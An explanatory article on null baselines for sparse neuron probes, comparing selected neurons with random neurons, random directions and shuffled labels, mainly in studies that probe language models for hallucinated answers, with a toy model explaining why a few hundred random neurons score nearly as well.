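# Null baselines for sparse probes: random neurons, random directions and shuffled labels

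## What is a sparse probe, and what does each baseline test?

A sparse probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a neural network's input or output from the activity of a small number of the network's neurons. The property might be that a text is in French, that a verb is in the past tense, or that the answer a language model is about to give is wrong. Researchers use sparse probes to find neurons that track such properties, and they usually report the number of neurons and the probe's score. A recent example that later studies have rechecked is *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which reported that fewer than 0.1% of a language model's neurons can reliably predict when the model will hallucinate, meaning that it gives a plausible but false answer.

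A score like that is hard to interpret alone. Neurons picked at random might have scored nearly as well, and a search through thousands of candidates can find one that looks predictive by chance. To check, researchers rerun the probe with one part of the setup randomized, and the score of the rerun is a null baseline. They can randomize the choice of neurons, the axes along which the probe reads the layer, or the labels, but only random labels give a chance level.

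### From a layer to a score

In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) put medical questions to Meditron-7B, a language model adapted to medicine, and sorted 20,912 of its answers into correct and hallucinated. About 56% were hallucinated. For each question, they also recorded the state of layer 14 of the network once the model had finished reading the prompt.

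The recorded values come from the layer's feed-forward block. This block multiplies the current token's vector by a matrix of learned weights to get a much longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to the entries, and multiplies the result by another matrix to restore the original length. The entries of the long vector are the layer's units, or neurons. A unit's value on a given input is its activation, and the number of units is the width, *d*. Meditron has a width of 11,008, so each answer has 11,008 activations and one label.

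The literature uses the word "neuron" more loosely than this suggests. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), who introduced the current form of sparse probing in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, use it only for activations taken immediately after the nonlinearity, which might make single units meaningful. They exclude the entries of the residual stream, the running vector passed from layer to layer, because they see no reason for its individual entries to mean anything. Most newer language models complicate this definition because they use a gate. The block computes two long vectors, passes one through the nonlinearity, and multiplies the two entry by entry. Vankadaru and colleagues probe only the vector that has passed through the nonlinearity, while Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, start from the product and subtract the gate's input from it. The choice may not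 matter much, since Vankadaru and colleagues' scores moved by less than 0.003 almost everywhere when they switched to a measure that uses the product and also weighs how strongly each unit writes to the rest of the network.

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a layer's activations, adds a constant, and converts the result into a probability, p = σ(w·a + b), where a is the vector of d activations, w the weights, b the constant and σ the logistic function. Fitting w and b to labelled examples is ordinary logistic regression. A k-sparse probe is a linear probe with at most k nonzero weights. At k = 1 it amounts to a threshold on a single neuron, and at k = d it is a dense probe on the full layer.

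A probe should be judged by its held-out score, which is its score on examples it did not see in training. Vankadaru and colleagues split their answers into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, repeat so that each part is tested once, and average the scores. Settings such as the strength of a penalty should also be chosen without using the test data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, choose theirs by validation score and use the test set only at the end.

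Accuracy is the share of held-out examples the probe classifies correctly. It is the simplest score to understand, but probably also the easiest to misread, because it depends on how common each class is. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model in the same medical study, hallucinated on 20.8% of the questions. A probe that ignored the activations and always predicted that the model had answered correctly would therefore be right 79.2% of the time.

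F1 combines precision (the share of flagged examples that are truly positive) with recall (the share of positive examples that the probe flags): F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Gurnee and colleagues prefer it because they care more about the positive class, the examples that have the property. F1 has no fixed chance level either. Flagging every answer as hallucinated yields an F1 of 0.72 on Meditron and 0.34 on Llama, only because their hallucination rates differ.

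AUROC avoids this problem because its chance level is 0.5 whatever the class balance. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. With selected units, the Meditron probe reaches an AUROC of 0.796, so it puts about one in five such pairs in the wrong order. A related measure for a single unit is the effect size d′, the distance between the two class means in units of the within-class standard deviation.

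### Which k units?

Even for k = 5, a layer of 11,008 units has about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ possible subsets. Finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in general. Researchers therefore use a rule to select the units. Gurnee and colleagues describe the main rules in a study that probed seven language models for over 100 features.

The fastest rules score each unit separately and keep the top k. Mean difference subtracts a unit's average activation over negative examples from its average over positive ones, and ranks units by the size of the gap. It takes very little compute, but it favours units with a large range, because multiplying a unit's activations by ten raises its score tenfold without changing how well it separates the classes. Dividing by the within-class spread removes this bias. The F-statistic, which Gurnee and colleagues also tried, makes this correction,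 and with two classes it ranks units in the same order as the absolute value of d′. Mutual information measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. It can detect patterns that a linear probe can't use, such as a unit whose activation is in the middle of its range for positives and at either extreme for negatives. Vankadaru and colleagues rank units by single-unit AUROC, folded so that a unit whose activation falls on hallucinations counts as much as one whose activation rises.

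A rule that scores units one at a time can pick ten units that all carry the same signal, in which case nine of them add little. The remaining rules select units jointly. L1 selection trains a dense probe with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most weights to exactly zero, and ranks units by their remaining weights. Gao and colleagues use this rule and let the penalty determine k. Adaptive thresholding starts from a large set, trains a probe, keeps the units with the largest weights, and repeats with a smaller k each time. Optimal sparse probing limits the probe to k non-zero weights and uses a solver that can prove, for small k, that no other subset fits the training data better. At k = 1 the solver is unnecessary because, as *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) points out, one can fit a separate classifier to every neuron and keep the best.

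Whatever rule selects the k units, Gurnee and colleagues then discard any weights it produced and fit a new logistic regression to those units. This refit makes baselines possible because the same regression can be fit to any k columns of numbers.

The rule used to select units had little effect on F1. Averaged over models and features, using the best layer each time, mean difference reached an F1 of 0.832 with one unit and 0.890 with eight. L1 selection reached 0.818 and 0.906, and optimal sparse probing reached 0.831 and 0.902. Mean difference took about 0.3 seconds per run, and the optimal method took 53 seconds. The comparison slightly favors mean difference, because Gurnee and colleagues first used it to cut each layer to 1,024 candidate units. For the optimal method they cut each layer to 50, and that method also often hit its one-minute time limit.

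The ranking of the rules also seems unstable. In those averages, mean difference leads L1 at one and two units but trails from three onwards. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found the opposite pattern on data with correlated concepts, with L1 ahead at low k and mean difference generally overtaking it between five and ten units. Mean difference is still a common default. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses it to select from 1 to 32 units on 113 classification tasks.

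The selection step can also contaminate the held-out score. If a researcher ranks the units on all the examples before splitting them for testing, the test examples influence which units the probe reads. Nested selection prevents this by repeating the ranking inside each training fold. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses nested selection when tuning its probes, which read the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of raw neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses activations as a larger set of rarely active features.

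### Why restrict the probe at all?

A dense probe on the full layer can show that information about a property is present, but it doesn't do much to locate it within the layer. With k = 1, Gurnee and colleagues could identify individual neurons and study them further. One such neuron, in a model with 70 million parameters, is active almost only on French text. Fixing it at zero raised the model's prediction loss on French sequences by 8% on average. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, fixing a single neuron at zero raised the loss by only 0.2%.

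The other use is to see how few units suffice. Researchers run the probe at many values of k and plot the score, a procedure Vankadaru and colleagues call a k-sweep. The curve is nearly flat from the first unit for some properties but climbs over a wide range of k for others. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for false statements, performance kept improving until about k = 1,024, where accuracy reached 90% on the best layer. They did not find the dedicated "falsehood" neuron they had hoped for.

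The bend in such a curve is an unreliable estimate of how many neurons the network uses. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for athletes that needs several neurons. The curve could look the same whether the network spreads "athlete" over several neurons that each respond to many unrelated things or has one neuron for footballers and another for baseball players. The bend can also leave out redundant neurons, because the smallest sufficient set need not include a second neuron that duplicates the first.

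High accuracy from any probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it to produce its output, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. None of the three baselines addresses this limit. They test how much of the score comes from the particular units, the choice of axes, or the search itself.

### What each baseline randomises

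For the random-unit baseline, the researcher draws k units at random from the same pool, refits the probe with the true labels, and scores it on the same held-out examples. A single draw can score well by luck, so researchers usually report the mean over several draws. The network is still trained and the labels are still true, so the probe can use any information spread through the layer. If thousands of units each correlate weakly with hallucination, a few chosen at random can score well above chance even when the experiment has no errors. A high random-unit score therefore suggests that the information is spread through the layer, and it would be a mistake to treat that score as the chance level.

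The random-neuron baseline tests whether the selected units predict the label better than randomly chosen ones. The lift is the score of the selected units minus the mean score of random units at the same k. If the lift is small, the selected units still predict the label, but the claim that the information is located specifically in them is weaker. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) concludes that the selected H-Neurons do predict hallucination, but that the evidence does not support the stronger claim that these specific neurons uniquely encode it. L1 selection seems to pick representatives from clusters of correlated units.

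The random-direction baseline replaces the units with random mixtures of units. In one version, Gurnee and colleagues multiply the activations by a random d × k orthogonal matrix and train the probe on the resulting k columns. The labels are still true, so this baseline also doesn't measure chance performance. Each column is a weighted sum over the entire layer, so a probe on ten random directions in Meditron is sparse only in the technical sense that it has ten inputs, each of which draws on all 11,008 units.

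The random-direction baseline is meant to test whether the neuron basis is special, meaning that the network tends to align properties with single neurons. Comparing the best k neurons with k random directions does not quite isolate this, because the neurons were selected and the directions were not. Gurnee and colleagues also ran a version in which both were selected. They multiplied the activations by a random d × d matrix, which gives as many random directions as there are neurons, and applied the same mean-difference selection to both sets.

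The shuffled-label baseline tests whether the procedure could score as high if the activations were unrelated to the property. The researcher permutes the labels among the examples and leaves the activations unchanged. This preserves the class sizes and the correlations between units, but removes any link between activations and property other than coincidence. The researcher then reruns the whole procedure, including the selection of units. With 11,008 units to search, some will match random labels fairly well in the training data by luck, and the researcher cannot tell how much that luck contributes to the score without repeating the search.

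Shuffling the labels also shows what accuracy to expect by chance, which is often not one half. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled the labels of whole sequences in several tasks and got control accuracies of about 0.50 on one and 0.24 on another, each matching what the label frequencies alone would give. A similar baseline is the control task, which Barez and colleagues credit to Hewitt and Liang. It gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, and it measures how much a probe can memorise. Gurnee and colleagues argue that sparse probes have too little capacity for memorisation to be much of a concern.

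| Baseline | What is random | What stays the same | Question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random units | which k units the probe reads | true labels, trained network, k, refit | Are these units special? | Units(k) |
| Random directions | the k axes, each a mixture of all d units | true labels, trained network, k, refit | Is the neuron basis special? | Dirs(k) |
| Shuffled labels | which example carries which label | activations, class sizes, selection rule, k, refit | Could this procedure score so high with nothing to find? | Shuf(k) |

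Sel(k) is the held-out score of the selected units with true labels, usually the main reported result, so the lift is Sel(k) − Units(k). Full is the score of a dense probe on the entire layer. Full can be lower than Sel(k), even though the dense probe has access to every unit the sparse probe reads. In the Meditron case, Full is 0.782, slightly below the selected units' 0.796. Overfitting is the likely reason, because in each fold the dense probe has to estimate 11,008 weights from about 16,700 training answers.

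## How accurate is a probe built on k randomly chosen neurons?

In language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a hallucination probe built on a few hundred random neurons scores nearly as well as one built on the same number of selected neurons. Selection helps most when the probe uses a few dozen neurons or fewer. The evidence comes mainly from two 2026 studies that measured accuracy at different values of k, one within a single layer and the other across whole networks.

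### Random neurons from one layer

Vankadaru and colleagues probed four models. Meditron, BioMistral-7B and PMC-LLaMA-7B are medical models, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the general-purpose comparison. Each model answered about 21,000 questions from four datasets. MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE contain multiple-choice exam questions, and the two parts of PubMedQA contain yes/no questions about biomedical research.

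The researchers first fitted a probe to every layer and kept the layer with the highest score, which was layer 17 for BioMistral, 14 for Meditron, 10 for PMC-LLaMA and 15 for Llama. They ranked that layer's units by single-unit AUROC. For a range of k, they then fitted one probe to the top k units and others to random sets of k units, with the same logistic regression each time. The random units therefore all come from the best-scoring layer, and random units from an arbitrary layer might do worse.

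| Model | Width | Selected units | 500 random units | Full layer | L1 probe | Units L1 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 14,336 | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 | 0.804 | 3,806 |
| Meditron-7B | 11,008 | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.800 | 1,619 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 11,008 | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 | 0.766 | 1,767 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14,336 | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 | 0.854 | 3,046 |

All scores in the table are AUROCs. The selected units score 0.002 to 0.007 higher than 500 random ones, which is about the size of the uncertainty in the selected score: its bootstrap 95% interval extends roughly 0.006 to either side. The random score falls inside that interval for three models and just below it for Meditron. Both probes classify the same answers, so a paired test would be more sensitive and might well detect a small real advantage. The difference is somewhat larger, from 0.008 to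 0.013, with the activation measure that includes each unit's output weights.

Vankadaru and colleagues do not state whether they used nested selection. If they did not, the true lifts are probably even smaller than these.

Probes on selected units outperform probes on random units mainly below about k = 50. The gap closes by about k = 300, which is 2 to 3% of the layer. Performance peaks for both somewhere between 300 and 750 units, then declines.

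Because of the decline, 500 random units beat the full layer in all four models, by 0.007 to 0.044. The likely cause is again that the full-layer probe overfits, and a stronger penalty would probably raise its score. The finding that random units match the full layer is therefore weaker than it sounds, and comparing them with selected units is more informative.

The L1 probe kept between 1,619 and 3,806 units, or 15 to 27% of the layer. Vankadaru and colleagues treat that number as an estimate of how many units the task needs. This seems doubtful, because the number depends on the strength of the penalty and 500 random units scored higher than the L1 probe for BioMistral and Llama. The L1 probe's largest lead over the random units was 0.011, for Meditron.

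Changing the activation measure also changes most of the ranking of units, though it barely changes the score. Depending on the model, only one to four of the top 50 units under one measure are also in the top 50 under the other. The two top-500 lists share 45 to 70 units, compared with about 17 to 23 expected by chance. The rankings are therefore not random, but the probe scores about equally well with many different sets of units.

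Vankadaru and colleagues also write in their abstract that low-dimensional random projections preserve most of the detection performance, but they give no score for these projections. The closest result in the paper is for the first principal component, the single direction along which the activations vary most, which reaches an AUROC of 0.763 to 0.791 on its own. That direction is not random, so its score doesn't show how well random projections perform.

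### How much of the medical score comes from the dataset?

The four medical datasets differ greatly in difficulty. Meditron hallucinated on 74% of the MedQA-USMLE questions, but on only 5% of the questions in the larger part of PubMedQA. A probe could therefore do well on the pooled questions by distinguishing exam questions from research questions, without detecting anything about the particular answer.

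The published counts are enough to work out how far this would go. Take a rule that ignores the activations and gives every question the hallucination rate of its dataset. Its AUROC is the probability that a random hallucinated answer comes from a dataset with a higher rate than a random correct answer does, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Σᵢ hᵢ (cᵢ/2 + Σⱼ cⱼ), where the inner sum runs over the datasets j with a lower hallucination rate than dataset i.

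Here hᵢ is the share of all hallucinated answers that come from dataset i, and cᵢ is the corresponding share of correct answers. The table lists the result alongside the probe scores on the pooled questions and the scores Vankadaru and colleagues got when they trained and tested a detector within one exam dataset.

| Model | Dataset alone | 500 random units | Selected units | Within MedMCQA | Within MedQA-USMLE |
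|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.719 | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.722 | 0.661 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.770 | 0.789 | 0.796 | 0.612 | 0.582 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.758 | 0.763 | 0.767 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.667 | 0.859 | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.785 |

For PMC-LLaMA, predicting from the dataset alone scores 0.758, and a probe on 500 random neurons scores only 0.005 higher. The gain for Meditron is not much larger. In these two models, the k-sweep probably measures mainly how easily a probe can detect the question type. Almost any few hundred neurons could plausibly carry that information, since a multiple-choice exam question looks quite unlike a yes/no question about a paper.

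Llama is a better test because its random units score 0.859, while the dataset alone gives 0.667. The units must therefore also carry a signal that separates good answers from bad ones within a dataset. BioMistral falls between Llama and the other two models. The evidence that a hallucination signal is spread over many neurons thus comes more from Llama and BioMistral than from the other two, and a k-sweep within a single dataset would test the claim better.

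### Random neurons from the whole network

Derogar Odolou and colleagues let the probe use neurons from all layers at once, a pool of roughly 460,000 in Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct and about 530,000 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The models gave free-form answers to general factual questions. As in the medical study, the researchers recorded activations at the end of the prompt.

The ranking used 8,000 answers, half truthful and half hallucinated, to prompts from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts grouped by type of relation. A neuron's rank depends on the gap between its mean values for the two classes, multiplied by the length of the vector through which it writes to the residual stream.

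In the first comparison, the probe uses as many neurons as the residual stream has entries, which is 4,096 for Mistral and Llama and 3,584 for Qwen. This is less than 1% of the pool. The researchers selected neurons using nested selection with three folds, so leakage could not inflate their accuracy. They then ran the same cross-validation on 50 random draws of neurons from all layers.

| Model | Selected neurons | Random neurons (mean of 50 draws) | Standard deviation across draws | Final residual stream |
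|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.002 | 0.797 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.738 | 0.753 | 0.005 | 0.727 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.753 | 0.768 | 0.003 | 0.736 |

In all three models, the selected neurons scored two to five standard deviations below the mean of the random draws. The margin is small, and for Qwen the selected score varied by 0.012 between folds, but selection clearly brought no benefit at this size. Without the random draws, the method would have seemed to work, because the selected neurons beat a probe on the final residual stream in every model.

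Part of the reason may be that most of the selected neurons come from the upper layers, where Derogar Odolou and colleagues suggest that many highly ranked neurons carry overlapping information. A uniform draw avoids this concentration because it spreads over all layers. In a later test, the researchers varied how many layers the ranking could use. Rankings limited to the first half or first three quarters of the network scored best in five of six combinations of model and dataset.

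They therefore made a stricter comparison. They trained new probes on the neurons ranked on CounterFact, using two other datasets: TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. For each k from 4 to 256, they compared the top k neurons with 250 random sets that had the same number of neurons in each layer. Any advantage for the top k has to come from the individual neurons rather than their layers, and it has to carry over to questions that weren't used to choose them.

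On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random mean in every model at every k, with the largest lead at the smallest values of k. So the ranking finds neurons that are better than randomly chosen ones, at least when the probe can use only a few.

The results on TruthfulQA are more mixed. The selected neurons lead up to k = 64 for Mistral and lead slightly up to k = 128 for Llama, but they never lead for Qwen. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, compared with 10,000 for training and 10,000 for testing in the TriviaQA sample, and its scores vary by about 0.01 to 0.03 between folds. A slight lead or deficit on TruthfulQA is therefore weak evidence either way.

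On TriviaQA, the score of a probe on the selected neurons rises quickly over the first few hundred neurons and peaks at 512 for Mistral and 256 for Qwen and Llama. A linear probe on 16 selected neurons already outscores one on the final residual stream. On TruthfulQA, the curves are less smooth and peak at higher neuron counts, though a probe on 256 selected neurons scores about as well as one on the final residual stream.

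All of these comparisons with random neurons use linear probes. Derogar Odolou and colleagues got their highest scores on selected neurons with a small neural network with three hidden layers, which reached 0.830 to 0.843 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.742 to 0.802 for the linear probe. They did not run that network on random neurons, so it is unclear how much of its score depends on how the neurons were selected.

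### Where the two curves agree

In both studies, the advantage of selecting neurons over choosing them at random shrinks as k grows. In both, a few hundred neurons are enough for a linear probe to get near its best score, and adding thousands more can lower the score.

The two studies get similar results from very different pools. In the medical study, 300 units are 2 to 3% of the layer. In the general-knowledge study, 256 neurons are about 0.05% of the network. This suggests that the number of neurons matters more than their share of the pool, although the general-knowledge study matched its random draws by layer, which makes its pool somewhat smaller in practice.

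The studies differ on what happens after the selected neurons' early lead shrinks. In the medical models, the random units catch up with the selected ones and stay level. Derogar Odolou and colleagues find the random neurons ahead on CounterFact, but they report random scores there only for probes that use thousands of neurons. On TriviaQA they report random scores only up to 256 neurons, where the selected neurons still lead. The two curves may cross, but no single dataset in their study covers both ranges.

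Derogar Odolou and colleagues also left the inputs of their linear probes unscaled, whereas Vankadaru and colleagues put all units on the same scale before fitting the probe. Leaving the inputs unscaled could favour the selected neurons, because the usual penalty on large weights then affects neurons with a wide range of values less, and ranking by difference in means also favours those neurons. If this had much effect, the win for random neurons on CounterFact is more striking and the win for selected neurons on TriviaQA a little less so.

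### Grammar, word forms and images

Random neurons also do well on properties unrelated to hallucination. Gurnee and colleagues note that even random neurons contained substantial information about the target at k = 1 to 8. Their averages use the best layer, which raises the scores of random neurons too, since a lucky draw in any layer counts.

Probes for grammaticality show much the same curve as probes for hallucination. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters to tell ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. They then tested the probes on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence contains a grammatical error. They used an L1 penalty to select 0.01% to 0.5% of the hidden-state entries across all layers, or about ten to several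 hundred entries. They compared these with an average over 30 random subsets of the same size.

Even very small random subsets carried a usable signal, but the selected entries outperformed them by a wider margin as the subsets got smaller. Two details limit the comparison with the hallucination studies. The entries belong to the residual stream, so they are not neurons in the narrow sense. Wang and colleagues also found that the selected entries were concentrated in the last layer, while the random subsets came from all layers, so some of the margin may come from choosing a better layer.

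When the probe predicts word forms, selected neurons keep their advantage over random ones at larger k. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) probed multilingual BERT, an older model with only 768 neurons per layer, for attributes such as tense, number and gender. They tested 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. With the same classifier, top-ranked neurons beat random ones at k = 10, 50 and 150, and the differences were statistically significant across the combinations. The test shows that top-ranked neurons do better but not by how much, so the advantage could be small by k = 150, when the probe uses about a fifth of the layer.

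The choice of classifier sometimes mattered more than the choice of entries. Antverg and Belinkov used two classifiers, one linear and one that models each class as a Gaussian distribution. In about half of the combinations, one classifier on random entries could outscore the other, even when the other used the entries its own method had ranked highest. A random baseline with a different classifier would therefore be a poor test of the selection.

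A single chosen neuron can still clearly outperform random ones. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) compares one chosen dimension of an attention head with 20 random dimensions from the same head and 20 from the whole pool. In four of five models, the chosen dimension reached an AUROC of at least 0.969, while the random ones averaged 0.65 to 0.75. This gap is far larger than any in the medical table, though a single random dimension also scored well above chance on average.

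In the fifth model, Qwen3-8B, the chosen dimension scored 0.665, below the average of 0.728 for random dimensions from the whole pool. This is less surprising given that the researchers chose the dimension for its causal effect, not its AUROC. Random scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.179, so a handful of draws at k = 1 gives only a rough estimate of the baseline.

Sweeps with a random-neuron comparison seem to be rare for sentiment, language identity and deception, so it is unclear whether those properties behave more like hallucination or word forms.

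In image models, the number of random neurons a probe needs depends heavily on the task. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) compared linear probes trained on random subsets of the last layer before the output with probes trained on the full layer, but not with probes trained on selected neurons. In ResNet50, an image classifier with 2,048 neurons in that layer, probes on a random 20% of the neurons came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR10, a dataset of ten kinds of everyday objects and animals. The results varied little between random draws.

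About 205 random neurons were enough to reach 90% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR10. With the same network, a probe on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower needed about 1,640, or 80% of the layer. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the number of classes may explain the difference, but a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds required only about 205. So a few hundred random neurons are often enough for a yes/no property such as hallucination, but some tasks require many more.

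## Why do random neurons do so well in wide layers?

Random neurons probably do well because many neurons in a wide layer each carry a little information about the label, and a probe that adds up a few hundred of them averages out most of their noise. Selected neurons have stronger signals, but they tend to carry overlapping information, so each extra one adds less. A probe on the full layer has all the information but also the most weights to estimate, so it can overfit. A toy layer with a few simple assumptions can produce all of these effects.

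### How weak signals add up

Suppose every unit's average activation is δ within-class standard deviations higher on hallucinated answers than on correct ones, once we flip the sign of any unit whose activation falls on hallucinations. The rest of each unit's variation is Gaussian noise, with correlation ρ between any two units.

No unit in this layer is better than any other, so the best linear probe gives them equal weight and simply adds them up. For k units, the class means of the sum differ by kδ. The variance of the sum is k, one for each unit, plus ρ for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing the squared difference by the variance gives the probe's squared effect size:

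d′² = (kδ)² / (k + k(k − 1)ρ) = kδ² / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random hallucinated answer higher than a random correct one. In units of the within-class standard deviation, the difference between the two scores has mean d′ and variance 2, because each score adds independent noise with variance 1. The difference is positive with probability Φ(d′/√2), so AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

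If ρ were zero, d′ would equal δ√k and grow without limit as k increased. With any positive ρ, d′ levels off at δ/√ρ, because adding units averages out the noise specific to each unit but not the noise they share.

With the invented values δ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.05, a single unit has an AUROC of about 0.58, which is barely useful. Ten units reach 0.71, 100 reach 0.81 and 500 reach 0.82, near the ceiling of about 0.83.

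The formula does not include the layer's width. A probe gets half of the maximum d′² from (1 − ρ)/ρ units and 95% of it from 19 times as many. With ρ = 0.05, that is 19 and 361 units, whether the layer has a thousand units or a hundred thousand. This would explain why a few hundred neurons were enough both in single medical layers and in pools of about half a million neurons. If so, a wide layer helps mainly because it has a few hundred units to draw from.

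The assumption of equal shifts is the least realistic one, and dropping it raises the ceiling. If the shifts vary between units with mean δ̄ and standard deviation s, the formula gains a second term:

d′² = kδ̄² / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) + ks² / (1 − ρ)

The second term exists because the probe can now subtract one unit from another, which cancels the shared noise but keeps the difference between their shifts. This term has no upper limit. With s = 0.05, the AUROC at 500 units rises from 0.82 to 0.89. But the probe must learn small differences between hundreds of units to get that gain, which takes a lot of training data.

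In the toy layer, the direction of greatest variance is also the best direction for the probe. Vankadaru and colleagues' medical results for PMC-LLaMA fit this well. The first principal component holds 77% of the variance, and a probe on that component alone scores 0.763, the same as one on 500 random units. In Llama, the first component holds 48% of the variance and a probe on it scores 0.791, while one on 500 random units scores 0.859. Llama's units must therefore carry information outside the shared direction, as unequal shifts would allow.

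The Gaussian assumption fails for Meditron. Its best single neuron has an effect size of 1.28, which the formula would convert to an AUROC of 0.82, higher than the 0.796 of the best probe on many selected units. The mix of datasets can explain this. About 95% of Meditron's hallucinated answers are to exam questions, compared with 44% of its correct ones. A unit that only distinguished exam questions from research questions would have an effect size of about 1.4 but an AUROC of 0.76. The formula therefore predicts the shape of a k-sweep better than its exact height.

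### Why top-ranked units lose their lead

Ranking units by how well they separate the classes picks those with a large δ. It also tends to pick units that respond to the same thing, and these are likely to share more of their noise. In the next table, which is an invented example, I give the top 100 units a smaller average shift and a lower correlation than the top 10 because they include weaker units.

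| Units | k | δ | ρ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Random | 10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Selected | 100 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Random | 100 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

Selected neurons do better than random ones at k = 10 but worse at k = 100. The performance of a single unit depends only on its shift δ, but the ceiling for a large set depends on δ²/ρ, where ρ is the noise correlation. Units with twice the shift of random ones therefore have a higher ceiling only if their noise correlation is less than four times as high, and in the example's top 10 it is six times as high.

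This would produce the pattern in the hallucination studies, where selected neurons lead at small k and random ones then catch up or overtake them. It is still a conjecture for the medical models, because Vankadaru and colleagues do not report how strongly the noise correlates within selected and random sets. Overlap should matter less when units are selected jointly. The averages from Gurnee and colleagues fit this, since L1 selection overtook mean difference once the probe had a few units.

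### Why the full layer can score lower

In the toy layer, extra units never hurt, because the probe has ideal weights. A real probe has to estimate its weights from n labelled examples. With n/2 examples in each class, an estimated class mean has an error variance of 2/n in each direction, so the difference between two class means has an error variance of 4/n. Over k directions these errors add up to 4k/n. The probe must also estimate how the noise correlates, which costs it a further factor of about √(1 − k/n). For a linear discriminant with no penalty on its weights, a standard approximation to the effect size on new examples is:

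d′(new) ≈ √(1 − k/n) × d′² / √(d′² + 4k/n)

The next table applies this to the first toy layer, with δ = 0.3, ρ = 0.05 and n = 16,700, which is roughly the number of training answers in each Meditron fold.

| k | AUROC with ideal weights | AUROC with estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.711 | 0.711 |
| 100 | 0.808 | 0.805 |
| 300 | 0.821 | 0.814 |
| 500 | 0.824 | 0.812 |
| 1,000 | 0.826 | 0.804 |
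| 5,000 | 0.828 | 0.730 |
| 11,008 | 0.828 | 0.638 |

With estimated weights, the toy layer's score peaks at around 300 units and then declines. The medical k-sweeps peak between 300 and 750 units, though the close match is partly luck, since δ and ρ are invented. The toy layer's decline of 0.17 is far too steep, as Meditron's full layer scores only 0.007 below 500 random units. One reason for the difference is that Vankadaru and colleagues penalise large weights, which limits overfitting. Another may be that much of the variance in the real layers lies along one direction.

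Overfitting should hurt more when there are fewer training examples per unit, and the results from the four medical models are consistent with this. BioMistral and Llama have about 1.2 training answers per unit, and their full layers score 0.038 and 0.044 lower than 500 random units. Meditron and PMC-LLaMA have about 1.5, and the gaps are 0.007 and 0.024. Four models are too few to establish a trend. A better test would be to add training answers and see whether the full layer overtakes the random subset.

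### Overlapping neurons in BERT and XLNet

*Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) directly measured the overlap between neurons in BERT and XLNet, two older language models. Each model has 9,984 neurons, with 768 in each of its 12 layers and 768 in the embedding layer. A neuron here is one entry of a layer's output, not a feed-forward unit.

The researchers computed the correlation between every pair of neurons and grouped those with similar activation patterns, ignoring the sign of the correlation. The grouping used no task labels. They then kept one random neuron from each group and trained a classifier on these. They repeated this for 11 tasks, four that involve classifying words or phrases and seven that involve whole sentences or pairs of sentences.

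When Dalvi and colleagues grouped neurons with an average correlation of at least about 0.3, BERT needed only 1,488 neurons on average, a cut of 85%. Its average score was 88.2%, compared with 88.3% for the full set. They report a larger cut of 92% for XLNet, but that figure uses the average neuron count for only the four word-level tasks. Over all 11 tasks, XLNet's cut is also about 85%.

Many of the neurons are close to duplicates. Even with a stricter correlation threshold of about 0.7, the researchers could remove half of BERT's neurons without lowering the average score. At that threshold, about 95% of the groups of correlated neurons came from a single layer or adjacent layers. This supports the idea that a ranking concentrated in a few layers picks up overlapping neurons, which Derogar Odolou and colleagues suspected of their own ranking.

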